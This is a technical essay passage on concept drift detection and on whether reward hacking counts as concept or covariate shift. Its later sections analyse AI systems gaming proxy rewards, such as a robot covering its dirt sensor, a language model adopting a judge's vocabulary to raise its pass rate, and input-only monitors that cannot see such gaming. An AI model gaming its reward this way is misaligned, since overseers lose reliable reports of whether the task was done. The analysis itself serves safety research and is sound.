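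Tests on a model's explanations can still detect input changes that simpler tests miss. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) trained a model on two independent features, then gave the features a correlation of 0.2. Each feature's own distribution stayed the same, and tests on the separate features found no change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). Tests on the explanations gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. But correlation is a property of P(X), so the change they detected was in the inputs. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect concept shift without new labels, and add that methods for estimating a model's accuracy from unlabelled data have the same limitation.

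### Two kinds of article

The earlier example of the property-news reader shows how large an undetected failure can be. Suppose half the articles are about homes to live in and half are about holiday homes. At first, the reader finds 90% of the articles about homes to live in relevant, and 10% of those about holiday homes. After the reader buys a home, the two rates swap.

| Article and label | Probability before | Probability after |
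|---|---|---|
| Home to live in, relevant | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Home to live in, not relevant | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Holiday home, relevant | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Holiday home, not relevant | 0.45 | 0.05 |

A classifier that learned the old rule labels the first kind relevant and the second kind not relevant. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, but its confidence is still 90% for every article, so anyone estimating accuracy from average confidence would still get 90%.

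P(Y) hasn't changed either, because half of all articles are relevant both before and after the shift. Knowing the total number of relevant articles therefore wouldn't help detect it. Detecting this shift requires labels paired with their inputs.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution in use has moved from the one in training. It is the average, over data from use, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and it is zero only if the distributions are the same. Since q(x, y) = q(x) q(y|x), and likewise for p, the logarithm splits into two parts:

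log [q(x, y)/p(x, y)] = log [q(x)/p(x)] + log [q(y|x)/p(y|x)].

Averaging both sides over the data in use gives

total divergence = divergence of P(X) + average divergence of P(Y|X).

*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) builds its tests on this identity. An input-only detector can estimate only the input term, which is zero for the property news. The conditional term is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76, because the new probability of an article and its label is nine times the old one in 90% of cases and a ninth of it in the other 10%.

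*An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) derives a similar sum from mutual information and calls its two terms covariate shift and concept shift. The second term also includes the effect of prior probability shift, so the paper uses "concept shift" more broadly than the strict definition allows.

A detector may miss part of the input term as well, because its score discards some of the information in the input. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, studies tests that rank each new example against earlier ones by a score and accumulate evidence if the ranks stop being uniform. No such test can detect a shift that leaves the distribution of its score unchanged. In the paper's demonstration, the test could not detect that handwritten letters had replaced handwritten digits, because the letters were sampled so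 that their scores had the same distribution as the digits' scores.

### When the inputs change too

The proof concerns pure concept shift. If P(X) changes along with P(Y|X), a detector can respond to the change in P(X). *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists changes in P(X) alone and changes in both P(X) and P(Y|X) as the only kinds detectable without labels.

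Suppose that when the reader's tastes reverse, the share of articles about holiday homes also rises from 50% to 60%. A batch of 1,000 articles now contains about 600 on holiday homes instead of 500. The difference is about six standard errors, so an alarm is almost certain. But the alarm would be just as likely if the reader's tastes had stayed the same, when the classifier's accuracy would be 90% instead of 10%. When the tastes do reverse, the input term of the divergence is only 0.02, about 1% of the total.

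In Y→X problems, where concept shift is a change in P(X|Y), P(X) usually changes too. When the spammers started to avoid the word "prize", the number of messages containing it fell from 230 to 70 per 1,000. That drop is about twelve standard errors, so an input-only detector would have detected it at once.

Maia Polo and colleagues simulate a similar case with two equally common classes and three features. Each feature has a mean of 0 in one class and 1 in the other. The simulation then adds a constant γ to every feature in both classes. If γ is 0.5, the overall mean of each feature rises from 0.5 to 1. With 100 inputs, this rise is about 4.5 standard errors for a single feature. P(Y|X) changes as well. An input whose features sum to 1.5 was equally likely to belong to either class before the shift, but afterwards it has an 18% chance of belonging to the class with the higher means.

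A concept shift in a Y→X problem leaves P(X) unchanged only if the changes in the different classes cancel:

Σ P(y) [q(x|y) − p(x|y)] = 0 for every x.

If only one class changes, no change in the other can offset it. For the detector to miss the spam shift, the share of legitimate mail containing "prize" would have had to rise from 5% to about 32% at the same time. There would still be 230 such messages per 1,000, but the probability that one of them was spam would have fallen from 87% to 17%. The changes in the property news example also cancel exactly, so the detector would miss that shift under either definition of concept shift.

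Such exact cancellation seems unlikely to happen by accident. A spammer could come close to it on purpose, but only by also influencing legitimate mail. In X→Y problems, a pure concept shift requires no coincidence, because a reader can change their mind without affecting which articles arrive.

### What the benchmarks tested

In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) found 61 publications on detecting drift without labels. Only ten described a suitable detector in enough detail to implement, and the researchers tested seven of these on eleven real data streams. They state as an assumption, not as a finding, that the detectors cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) unless P(X) changes too. Most of the artificial streams in standard software libraries change only the labelling rule, so the researchers considered them unsuitable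 and built two new ones whose inputs also change. Four of the seven detectors, in their best configurations, detected all 30 drifts in both new streams.

Results on real data were less clear. Only one stream had known drift dates to score against, and it contained five drifts. D3 scored best overall. It trains a classifier to distinguish recent inputs from older ones and signals drift if the classifier succeeds. D3 reacted quickly and seldom gave false alarms, but its best configuration missed three of the five drifts.

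For the other streams, Lukats and colleagues used indirect measures such as the accuracy of a classifier that restarts its training after every alarm. They warn that this measure favours detectors that raise frequent alarms. In one stream with 40 classes, the items arrive in such an orderly sequence that predicting the previous item's class is right about 90% of the time. Frequent restarts make the classifier rely on the latest labels, which helps on such a stream even if the alarms are meaningless. A detector can therefore seem to handle concept shift in a benchmark when the improvement comes from the labels used in retraining.

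Solozobov tested strict concept shift using 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club. A model trained on loans from 2008 predicted defaults in each of the next ten years. Four monitors tracked the input features, the predicted risks, and the uncertainty and confidence of the predictions. Solozobov then flipped the recorded outcomes of some loans, from 3% of them in 2009 to 25% from 2013 onwards. This changed none of the monitors' readings in any year. A companion study of payment fraud had the same result.

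Solozobov describes this as a structural verification. The monitors never received the outcomes, so any other result would have meant a programming error. A more informative comparison used two versions of the data, with the same noise added to three features in each. One version kept the original outcomes, and the other had up to 20% of them flipped. The monitors responded to the noise, but their readings were identical in both versions, so the alarm gave no information about the change in the rule, as with the property news.

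All four monitors also exceeded their thresholds every year from 2012 onwards, even without any artificial change, because borrowers and lending standards had changed since 2008. A lender would have had a permanent alarm, whether or not the model's predictions were still right.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) introduces four kinds of drift, including changes in class frequencies and swapped class labels, into seven real data streams. Separate results for each kind are useful because swapping labels does not change the inputs. If an input-only detector scores well on label swaps, the test is probably flawed.

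### Claims to track P(Y|X) without labels

Some researchers claim that their methods detect changes in P(Y|X) from unlabelled inputs. Each method relies on an assumption that excludes pure concept shift, usually that P(Y|X) doesn't change without some visible change in the inputs.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, propose tracking P(Y|X) "vicariously" by counting the inputs in a classifier's margin, the region near its decision boundary where it is uncertain. The method ignores input changes elsewhere, and it gave far fewer false alarms than detectors that monitor all the features. They report that it performed about as well as a detector with full access to labels, on six datasets with artificial drift and four from cybersecurity. The method relies on harmful changes affecting how many inputs fall in the margin. This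 is plausible for malware, whose writers may alter their files until they just get past a classifier. In the property news example, however, the number of articles in the margin wouldn't change.

*STUDD* (2021) trains a second model, the student, to imitate the predictions of the first, the teacher, and raises an alarm if the student starts to imitate the teacher less well. This can reveal unfamiliar inputs, on which the two models may disagree. But both models are fixed, so on familiar inputs they agree as often as before, whether or not the teacher's predictions are still correct.

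Other methods, which Solozobov reviews, train a second model to estimate the first model's errors. These methods assume that errors still occur on the same kinds of input. An error model trained before the reader bought a home would still predict a 10% error rate for both kinds of article after the true rate had risen to 90%.

Solozobov suggests that disagreement among several models might reveal a manipulated decision rule even if the inputs appear unchanged. Solozobov's own proof rules this out for fixed models, unless the inputs have changed in a way that the other monitors missed. If one of the models keeps learning from new labels, disagreement can reveal a new rule, but then the method requires labels.

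Methods for prior probability shift do recover a new P(Y|X) from unlabelled inputs, because they assume that P(X|Y) is fixed. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) studies a weaker assumption, under which the label and a few features may shift together, but the distribution of the remaining features given the label and those few stays the same. One way to estimate such a shift is to find the one that best fits the new inputs. If P(X) hasn't changed, assuming no shift fits them perfectly, so this method would still miss a strict concept shift.

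### How many labels are enough?

Labels make the problem much easier. Suppose a model was 90% accurate, and an engineer checks its predictions against the labels of a random sample from use. Let e₀ be the old error rate and e₁ the new one. The number of labels needed is roughly

n = [(a√(e₀(1 − e₀)) + b√(e₁(1 − e₁))) / (e₁ − e₀)]².

Here a sets the false-alarm rate and b sets the chance of detecting the fall. With a = 1.645, 5% of samples cause a false alarm if accuracy hasn't fallen. With b = 1.28, the test detects the fall 90% of the time. A weekly test at the 5% rate would give two or three false alarms a year, so the last column uses a stricter threshold of three standard errors (a = 3).

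| New accuracy | Labels needed, 5% false alarms | Labels needed, three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 55 |
| 80% | 100 | 200 |
| 85% | 360 | 740 |
| 88% | 2,100 | 4,300 |
| 89% | 8,000 | 17,000 |

Detecting a fall in accuracy half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. For the property news, where accuracy falls to 10%, three labels are enough. If the alarm goes off when at least two of the three predictions are wrong, the false-alarm rate is 2.8% and the chance of detecting the shift is 97%.

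The size of the data stream doesn't appear in the formula. Sethi and Kantardzic illustrate the cost of labels with a hate-speech classifier for Twitter, which then received about 500 million tweets a day. Labelling 0.5% of them at $1 per 50 tweets would cost $50,000 a day. That is 2.5 million labels, far more than it takes to check overall accuracy. At the same price, the 200 labels needed to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would cost $4, and even the 17,000 in the last row would cost $340.

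A small random sample can miss a change that affects few inputs. Suppose the rule reverses for 5% of inputs, and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 10%. Overall accuracy falls by 4 points, and detecting that drop at the 5% false-alarm rate takes about 550 randomly sampled labels, though three would be enough if the engineer knew which inputs to check.

How a detector uses its labels also affects how quickly it detects a shift. The Drift Detection Method, which Sethi and Kantardzic describe, tracks a running error rate and raises an alarm when the rate is about three standard errors above its lowest level. Because the rate includes all the old data, the method becomes slower over time. After 10,000 labels at 90% accuracy, it would need about 640 more to detect a fall to 80%, compared with 200 in a fresh sample. Other detectors avoid this by comparing a recent window with an earlier one. *Learner-based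 Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reviews 15 detectors, including some based on control charts, like the Drift Detection Method, and others based on windows or ensembles.

Some labels can't be obtained in time at any price. Solozobov gives delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. No annotator can determine today whether a new borrower will default next year, so a lender has to wait or use early signs, such as missed payments, as imperfect labels. Suppose an early sign is wrong in 20% of cases, independently of the model's mistakes. If true accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, measured accuracy falls only from 74% to 68%, and detecting the drop takes about 480 cases instead of 100. Using early signs may still be worthwhile if they arrive a year earlier, although the relation between missed payments and default can change too.

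### Telling the shifts apart

A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the rule has changed, because covariate shift can also cause it by making difficult inputs more common, as in the earlier Gaussian example. The rule can also change without affecting the best prediction. If 60% of articles about homes to live in were relevant, down from 90%, recommending them would still be right more often than not.

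Maia Polo and colleagues separate the shifts by training two classifiers to distinguish training data from deployment data. One classifier receives both inputs and labels, and they use its odds to estimate the total divergence. The other receives only inputs, and they use it to estimate the divergence in inputs. Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives an estimate of the conditional term, which measures the change in P(Y|X). To test whether this estimate is larger than expected by chance, they repeatedly replace the deployment labels with random draws from an estimate of P(Y|X), recompute the conditional term, and compare the results with the original value. The false-alarm rate is approximately right if the estimate of P(Y|X) is good.

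One experiment gradually mixed handwritten digits from a second collection into the first. The tests found changes in P(X) and P(X|Y) but no clear change in P(Y|X), which suggested that importance weighting would adequately correct for the shift. It did improve the classifier's accuracy. Another experiment changed only how common the classes were in sets of images and product reviews. The tests then found changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) but not in P(X|Y), which is the pattern of prior probability shift.

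*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) uses a similar pair of classifiers but compares their losses on held-out data. For the property news, a classifier that receives only the article can only guess whether it comes from before or after the change, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.693. A classifier that also receives the label can be right 90% of the time, with a loss of 0.325. The difference of 0.368 measures the change in P(Y|X). Oda also swapped the labels of two easily confused classes in a region containing 22% of a forest-type dataset. The input monitors registered exactly zero, while the comparison with labels detected the change at nine standard errors.

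This method also can't detect a change in P(Y|X) when the old and new inputs don't overlap at all. The classifier that receives only inputs can already separate them perfectly, so adding labels can't improve it, and the measured change is zero whatever has happened to the rule. Oda therefore treats a low value as inconclusive if the inputs are very different.

Some tests that use labels respond only to changes in P(Y|X), the rule relating inputs to labels. In *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026), the score is the probability density of the label given the input under the old rule. In one simulation, the average input and the average label both rose by 2, so the typical label for any given input rose by 1. The evidence for a change exceeded 10²⁵⁵ to 1. In another, the average input moved by 20 standard deviations and the average label by 10, exactly as the old rule predicts. The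 test detected no change, and the model's predictions remained as reliable as before. In this second simulation, P(X) changed and P(Y|X) stayed the same, although Solozobov cites the result as an example of the opposite.

Measuring an additional variable can reveal some concept shifts without labels. If an omitted variable caused the shift, as English fluency did in the income example, a detector that receives this variable can pick up the change in its distribution. Determining whether that change affects the labels still requires labelled data from before or after the shift. Such a variable also doesn't always exist, as in the case of the new fraud law.

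## Whether a proxy reward parting from intent is concept shift

A system trained on a proxy reward can score well without doing what its designer wanted. This is arguably concept shift, if the proxy reward is the input and the true reward R* is the label. A high proxy reward usually went with a high R* in training but later doesn't, so P(R*|proxy) has changed.

If this decoupling of proxy and true reward is a strict concept shift, input-only detectors cannot detect it and reweighting old data cannot correct for it, whereas both methods may work if it is covariate shift.

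### A correlation that breaks under optimization

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on the same observation. The definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy reward is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

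The first condition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies. For example, optimizing the negative of the true reward lowers the true reward, but nobody would call that hacking. The second condition makes the base policy the threshold, so a mediocre policy that still beats it doesn't count as hacking.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave an earlier, stricter definition, calling a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that if the policy may be any rule for choosing actions, including a random one, this holds only in trivial cases, such as when one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any proxy can therefore rise while the true reward falls. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the two rewards correlate on the states and actions the base policy visits.

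Their main example is a traffic simulator with a few autonomous cars among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy optimized for average speed makes the autonomous cars block the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramps stand still. The true reward is about −2,280 for the base policy and −57,380 for the optimized one.

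The correlation between the two rewards has clearly broken down. But a correlation summarizes a whole joint distribution, so we can't tell from the breakdown alone whether the relation between the rewards changed or only the mix of situations.

### A robot that covers its sensor

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess, so it might close its eyes. Suppose such a robot receives a reward of 1 if its sensor detects no dirt at the end of a run, and each run ends in one of three ways.

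| Outcome of a run | Proxy reward | True reward R* | Share in training | Share later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office is clean | 1 | 1 | 80% | 10% |
| Dirt is in view | 0 | 0 | 19% | 19% |
| Something covers the sensor and the office is dirty | 1 | 0 | 1% | 71% |

The robot earns its reward in 81% of runs, both in training and later. In training, about 99% of rewarded runs (80 of every 81) leave the office clean. Later, about 12% do (10 of every 81). The correlation between the proxy reward and the intended reward falls from 0.97 to 0.16.

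For someone who sees only the reading, this is a strict concept shift. P(X) is the same, since the sensor still reports no dirt in 81% of runs, but P(R*|X) has changed.

### The same runs with more of the situation in view

Now suppose the input is the whole situation, including the floor and whatever is on the sensor. The designer still wants a clean floor, as in training, so R* is the same function of the situation, equal to 1 if the floor is clean and 0 if it isn't. P(R*|situation) therefore hasn't changed. Only the frequencies of the three situations have, so this is covariate shift.

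Most formal work on reward hacking describes it this way. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats both the true reward and the observed reward as fixed functions of the state. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The shower would always have had that effect, but the robot now spends its time there.

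*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) optimized policies for randomly chosen proxy rewards in small simulated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization became stronger. Both reward functions stayed fixed within each experiment, so every fall came from a change in what the policy did. For reward models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an "alignment analogue of covariate shift", because people rate responses from one distribution and the optimized policy produces responses from another.

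The KL divergence from the previous section shows how the two descriptions of the robot fit together. For the whole situation, the divergence between training and later use is

0.10 ln(0.10/0.80) + 0.19 ln(0.19/0.19) + 0.71 ln(0.71/0.01) ≈ 2.82.

| Input | What changes | Divergence of inputs | Divergence of P(R*\|input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole situation | Covered runs rise from 1% to 71% | 2.82 | 0 |
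| Reading, and whether the sensor is covered | Covered runs rise from 1% to 71% | 2.82 | 0 |
| Reading alone | Rewarded runs that are clean fall from 99% to 12% | 0 | 2.82 |

The total divergence is the same in every row because the reading and R* together identify which of the three outcomes occurred. Leaving the cover out of the inputs moves all of the divergence to the rule.

The choice of input also determines whether old data can correct the error. If the input is the whole situation, the importance weights are 0.125 for clean runs, 1 for runs with dirt in view and 71 for covered runs. Among the old rewarded runs, clean ones then have a total weight of 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.10 and covered ones 0.01 × 71 = 0.71, so the weighted share of clean runs is 12%. This estimate is correct and needs no new labels for R*. Importance-weighted reward models use the same idea. If the input is the reading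 alone, every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 99%.

Even when the correction works, it is fragile, because only about ten of the 1,000 training runs were covered, and those ten account for 71% of the weight.

One objection to the covariate reading is that it can be made to fit almost any case, just as "grue" fits every emerald seen so far. The rule may be constant given the whole situation, but nobody ever observes the whole situation, so that constancy may not help.

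But the second row of the table needs only one extra variable, which may already be recorded. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that a reward function of the robot's actions and observations can always, in principle, be equivalent to the true objective, though it is often too complicated to use. A log of motor commands would show the robot reaching for its own sensor, but the score does not use that log.

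The opposite objection is that one extra variable is never enough. Suppose engineers add a cover switch, and the robot learns to sweep dirt under a rug. The sensor detects no dirt and the switch registers no cover, but a smaller share of the runs with these readings now leave the office clean. This is concept shift again, even on the richer input. Each added variable removes the concept shift only for exploits that it distinguishes from real cleaning.

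### Behaviours that share a score

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose the proxy compression hypothesis in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Under this hypothesis, what people want depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and an evaluator compresses these into something much simpler, often a single number. This loses information, so different behaviours receive the same score. A flawed grader might give equal marks to a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

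The robot scores 1 for either a clean office or a covered sensor. P(R*|score) averages over all the behaviours with that score, so it depends on how common each one is, just as the apparent rule for managers' incomes depended on how many spoke fluent English.

The hypothesis also explains why the mix would change. Optimization favours whichever high-scoring behaviour is easier to produce, and covering a sensor takes less work than cleaning an office. A third part of the hypothesis is that when people revise an evaluator along with the policy, the two may converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

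The claim about information is hard to dispute, because if a score merges good and bad behaviours, nothing about the score keeps their proportions constant. The claim about cost is empirical and presumably depends on the task. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that compression doesn't prove that hacking must occur, since a single number can rank behaviours perfectly for a particular task. An evaluator can also have all the relevant information and misjudge it, in which case adding variables won't help.

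Research on how people, such as loan applicants, respond to classifiers makes a similar distinction. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls a response "improvement" if it has a positive effect on the outcome the classifier is meant to predict, and "gaming" if it changes only the prediction. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) derives the resulting shifts. If people change features that don't affect the outcome, both P(X) and P(Y|X) can change. If they change only features that cause the outcome, and these features are independent of the unobserved causes, P(Y|X) stays the same and the result is covariate shift.

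The robot fits this pattern, although Horowitz and Rosenfeld study people, not rewards. A sensor reading doesn't make an office clean. Changing the floor changes the reading, but if the robot changes the reading without changing the floor, the reading no longer has the same relation to the floor.

The floor causes the reading, so predicting cleanliness from the reading is a Y→X problem, where concept shift requires P(Y) to stay fixed. The probability that the sensor detects no dirt in a dirty office rises from 5% to 79%, but the share of clean offices also falls from 80% to 10%. Under the causal definitions, the robot's case is therefore a mixed shift, even for someone who sees only the reading. It is a strict concept shift only under the definition that uses probabilities and ignores causal direction.

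### Hacking while P(R*|proxy) stays the same

The argument for concept shift assumes that P(R*|proxy) changes whenever optimization ruins a proxy. It doesn't have to.

In best-of-n selection, a model generates n candidate answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. The model stays the same. Selection depends only on the score, so among candidates with the same prompt and score, the returned ones are as likely to be good as the others. Selection therefore leaves P(R*|score) for that prompt unchanged.

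The true reward can fall anyway. Wahi gives an example with five possible answers:

| Answer | Probability under the base policy | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The first three answers make up 96% of what the model produces, and among them a higher score means a better answer. The correlation between score and true reward under the base policy is 0.93. Answer e's score is misleading from the start, but e is too rare to have much effect when n is small. As n grows, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10, because e becomes more likely to appear among the candidates and wins whenever it does.

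This is reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, and it is covariate shift whether we treat the answer or only its score as the input. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this mechanism extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

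Choosing among the robot's runs by their readings would likewise never produce the shift in the example, because about 99% of the selected runs would be clean however many candidates there were. For P(R*|reading) to fall, the robot has to change its behaviour to favour covered runs over clean ones, even though both earn 1. It might do so because covering the sensor takes less effort than cleaning. Covering might also be more reliable, since an attempt to clean can fail and leave dirt in view, while a covered sensor never detects any.

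### What a detector would notice

A detector that receives only the sensor reading can't detect the change, because the reward rate stays at 81%. If it also records whether the sensor is covered, it can raise an alarm when the sensor is covered in at least two of ten runs. This rule gives a false alarm in about 0.4% of batches from training and almost never misses the change.

The constant reward rate makes the example clear but unrealistic, because optimization usually raises the proxy score. If, after further training, 5% of runs end with a clean office, 1% with dirt in view and 94% with a covered sensor, the reward rate rises from 81% to 99%. Over 100 runs, that increase exceeds four standard errors, so even the detector that uses only the reading will detect it.

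However, better cleaning could raise the reward rate just as much. If 98% of runs end with a clean office, 1% with dirt in view and 1% with a covered sensor, the reward rate is also 99%. The sensor readings have the same distribution as in the earlier case, but 99% of rewarded runs now end with a clean office, compared with 5% before. A team that treated every rise in reward as a warning would therefore also flag every successful training run.

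Wahi reports a production case in which a language model judged another system's explanations. A revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects, a separate measure of how well it did its task, didn't change.

Including the cover in the detector's input helps because honest and dishonest runs then look different. But the detector responds to the cover, not the dirt. If a new version of the robot covered its sensor to keep it dry while mopping, the detector would raise the same alarm even when the offices were clean. Someone would have to inspect a few covered runs to find out whether the offices had been cleaned.

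### Limiting how far the policy drifts

If decoupling comes from new situations, keeping the policy close to the old ones should limit the damage. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that it does. They measure drift by the χ² divergence between the policy-induced distributions of situations and actions. With p for the base policy and q for the new one, this is

χ² = Σ q²/p − 1.

Let Δ* be the gain in average true reward over the base policy and Δ the gain in proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

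Δ* ≥ (1/r) [Δ − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

A policy is therefore certain to beat the base policy if its gain in proxy reward is large enough relative to its drift. A stronger original correlation allows more drift.

When the robot's shares of clean runs, runs with dirt in view and covered runs change from 80%, 19% and 1% to 10%, 19% and 71%, χ² is 49.6 and Δ is zero. The theorem then allows the share of clean runs to fall by up to 72 percentage points, and it actually falls by 70. If clean runs instead rise to 90%, runs with dirt in view fall to 9% and covered runs stay at 1%, χ² is only 0.065. The theorem then guarantees that the share of clean runs rises by at least 7.9 points, and it actually rises by 10.

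Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound by considering the worst true reward that is compatible with the correlation:

Δ* ≥ rΔ − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − Δ²).

For the robot's bad turn, this allows a fall of exactly 70 points, which is what happens.

These guarantees also depend on the choice of input. If an engineer measured drift on the sensor readings alone, χ² would be zero and the robot would appear as safe as before. But the theorem doesn't apply to that calculation, because it requires the true reward to be a function of the variables on which drift is measured. A drift limit therefore has to include the cover, just as a detector does.

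A smaller drift from the base policy isn't always better, either. A policy that leaves the office clean in 99% of runs and covers the sensor in 1% has a χ² of 0.24. A policy that shifts 4 percentage points of runs from clean to covered has a lower χ², 0.16, even though it is worse than the base policy. Wahi makes the same point with a counterexample in which policies that can move farther from the base have less opportunity to exploit the proxy's errors.

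Laidlaw and colleagues tested drift limits in five environments. In one, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the median true reward for three of the environments. The last two columns are for limits based on χ² divergence. The first of these limits compares the policies' choices of action in each situation, and the second compares their distributions of situations and actions.

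| Environment | Base policy | No limit | Limit on actions | Limit on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

In glucose monitoring, the policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Slightly smaller doses hardly change the distribution of actions, but over time they take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The limit on actions didn't prevent this because the important shift was in the situations. The results are for the best strength of each limit. Someone who couldn't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength another way, and the formula the theory suggests requires an estimate of r.

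### Is learning itself a distribution shift?

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* would not call the robot's change a distribution shift. Under its taxonomy, a shift requires a change in at least one of five components: the starting states, the observations, the dynamics, the reward mechanism, or the implementation of the policy, such as the numerical precision at which it runs. Ordinary updates to the policy during training don't count, even if they alter all the data the policy produces.

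When the robot learns to cover its sensor, only its policy changes. The sensor still responds to light as it did before, and the same rule converts its reading into a reward. An engineer who replaced the sensor would shift the observation mechanism, and one who made the reward depend on dust as well as visible dirt would shift the reward mechanism. In one of the paper's experiments, the penalty for hitting an obstacle drops from 10 to 1 in the middle of training, so the same event earns a different reward.

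The taxonomy classifies causes, whereas covariate shift is a relation between two datasets, whatever caused the difference, so the two are compatible. The taxonomy is right to focus on the policy rather than the environment when the policy is responsible. But a reward model trained on the old policy's behaviour still has to score the new policy's behaviour, and it can fail for the same reasons as any model under covariate shift. The paper treats the corresponding mismatch in learning from stored data as a coverage problem.

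The paper also gives an example of a change that can't be seen from a set of observations. An agent starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases, but when it does, the agent is on the left in the first case and on the right in the second. The robot's change can't be seen from its 81% for the same reason, although the cause there is the policy. The agent in the room can discover the mirroring by moving.

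The taxonomy includes only the reward that the system receives, not the true reward. A growing gap between the two therefore counts as a shift under the taxonomy only if one of the five components also changes.

### When the designer's wishes change

So far R* has been a fixed function of the situation, but sometimes it changes. Suppose an office manager wants the robot to put away papers left on desks, and the robot learns to do so. Then an important document disappears, and the manager decides that papers should stay where they are. The robot does what it did before, in the same offices and for the same reward, but many of its runs are no longer what the manager wants.

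This is concept shift on any input that omits the manager's decision. More information about the floor, the desks or the sensor doesn't help, because two identical runs, one before the decision and one after, have different true rewards. Limiting drift doesn't help either, because the policy hasn't moved and χ² is zero. The theorem no longer applies, since it assumes a single true reward.

The decision could be part of the input, for example as a written instruction the robot receives before each run. The rule "do what the current instruction asks" would then stay the same while the instructions changed. But as with the new fraud law, training contains no examples from after the change, unless the designer varied the instructions. A robot trained under several instructions about papers might handle a new decision well.

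In practice, this case can be hard to distinguish from the covered sensor, because in both, high rewards no longer go with the manager's satisfaction. One test is to show the manager recordings of old runs. If the manager now rejects runs that used to be acceptable, the manager's wishes have changed. If the old verdicts still hold, the new runs differ from the old ones. The test requires recordings that include whatever the manager cares about, and a manager who judges consistently when their wishes haven't changed.

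### Situations never met in training

In the original example, the sensor was covered in 1% of the training runs, which provided some evidence of how the designer would judge such runs. If it had never been covered in training, the proxy reward would have matched the true reward in every training run, with a correlation of 1. Yet a policy that covered the sensor in every run would still have earned a perfect proxy reward.

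The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues does not cover such a policy, because it applies only to situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng explain that the correlation between the proxy and the true reward does not constrain the true reward outside those situations and actions, so it may be arbitrarily bad there.

It seems reasonable to treat the covered sensor as covariate shift beyond the support, with the rule unchanged, because the designer wanted a clean office and would have said so if asked. But no label from training can test whether the rule is unchanged, as with the newsletters in Finnish. In stranger cases, the designer may never have had an answer that could stay the same. If the robot keeps the office clean by locking the staff out, the designer may never have considered whether a few hours of that would be acceptable.

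Everitt and colleagues prove a limit on how much a system can learn about such cases from its observed reward. A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best possible policy. If any true reward function and any corruption of it are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with an opposite one. In the second world, every true reward R, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes 1 − R, and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. A policy therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and whatever true reward it gains in one it loses in the other. The robot in the shower may suspect that its reward there is false, but if it bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the false one.

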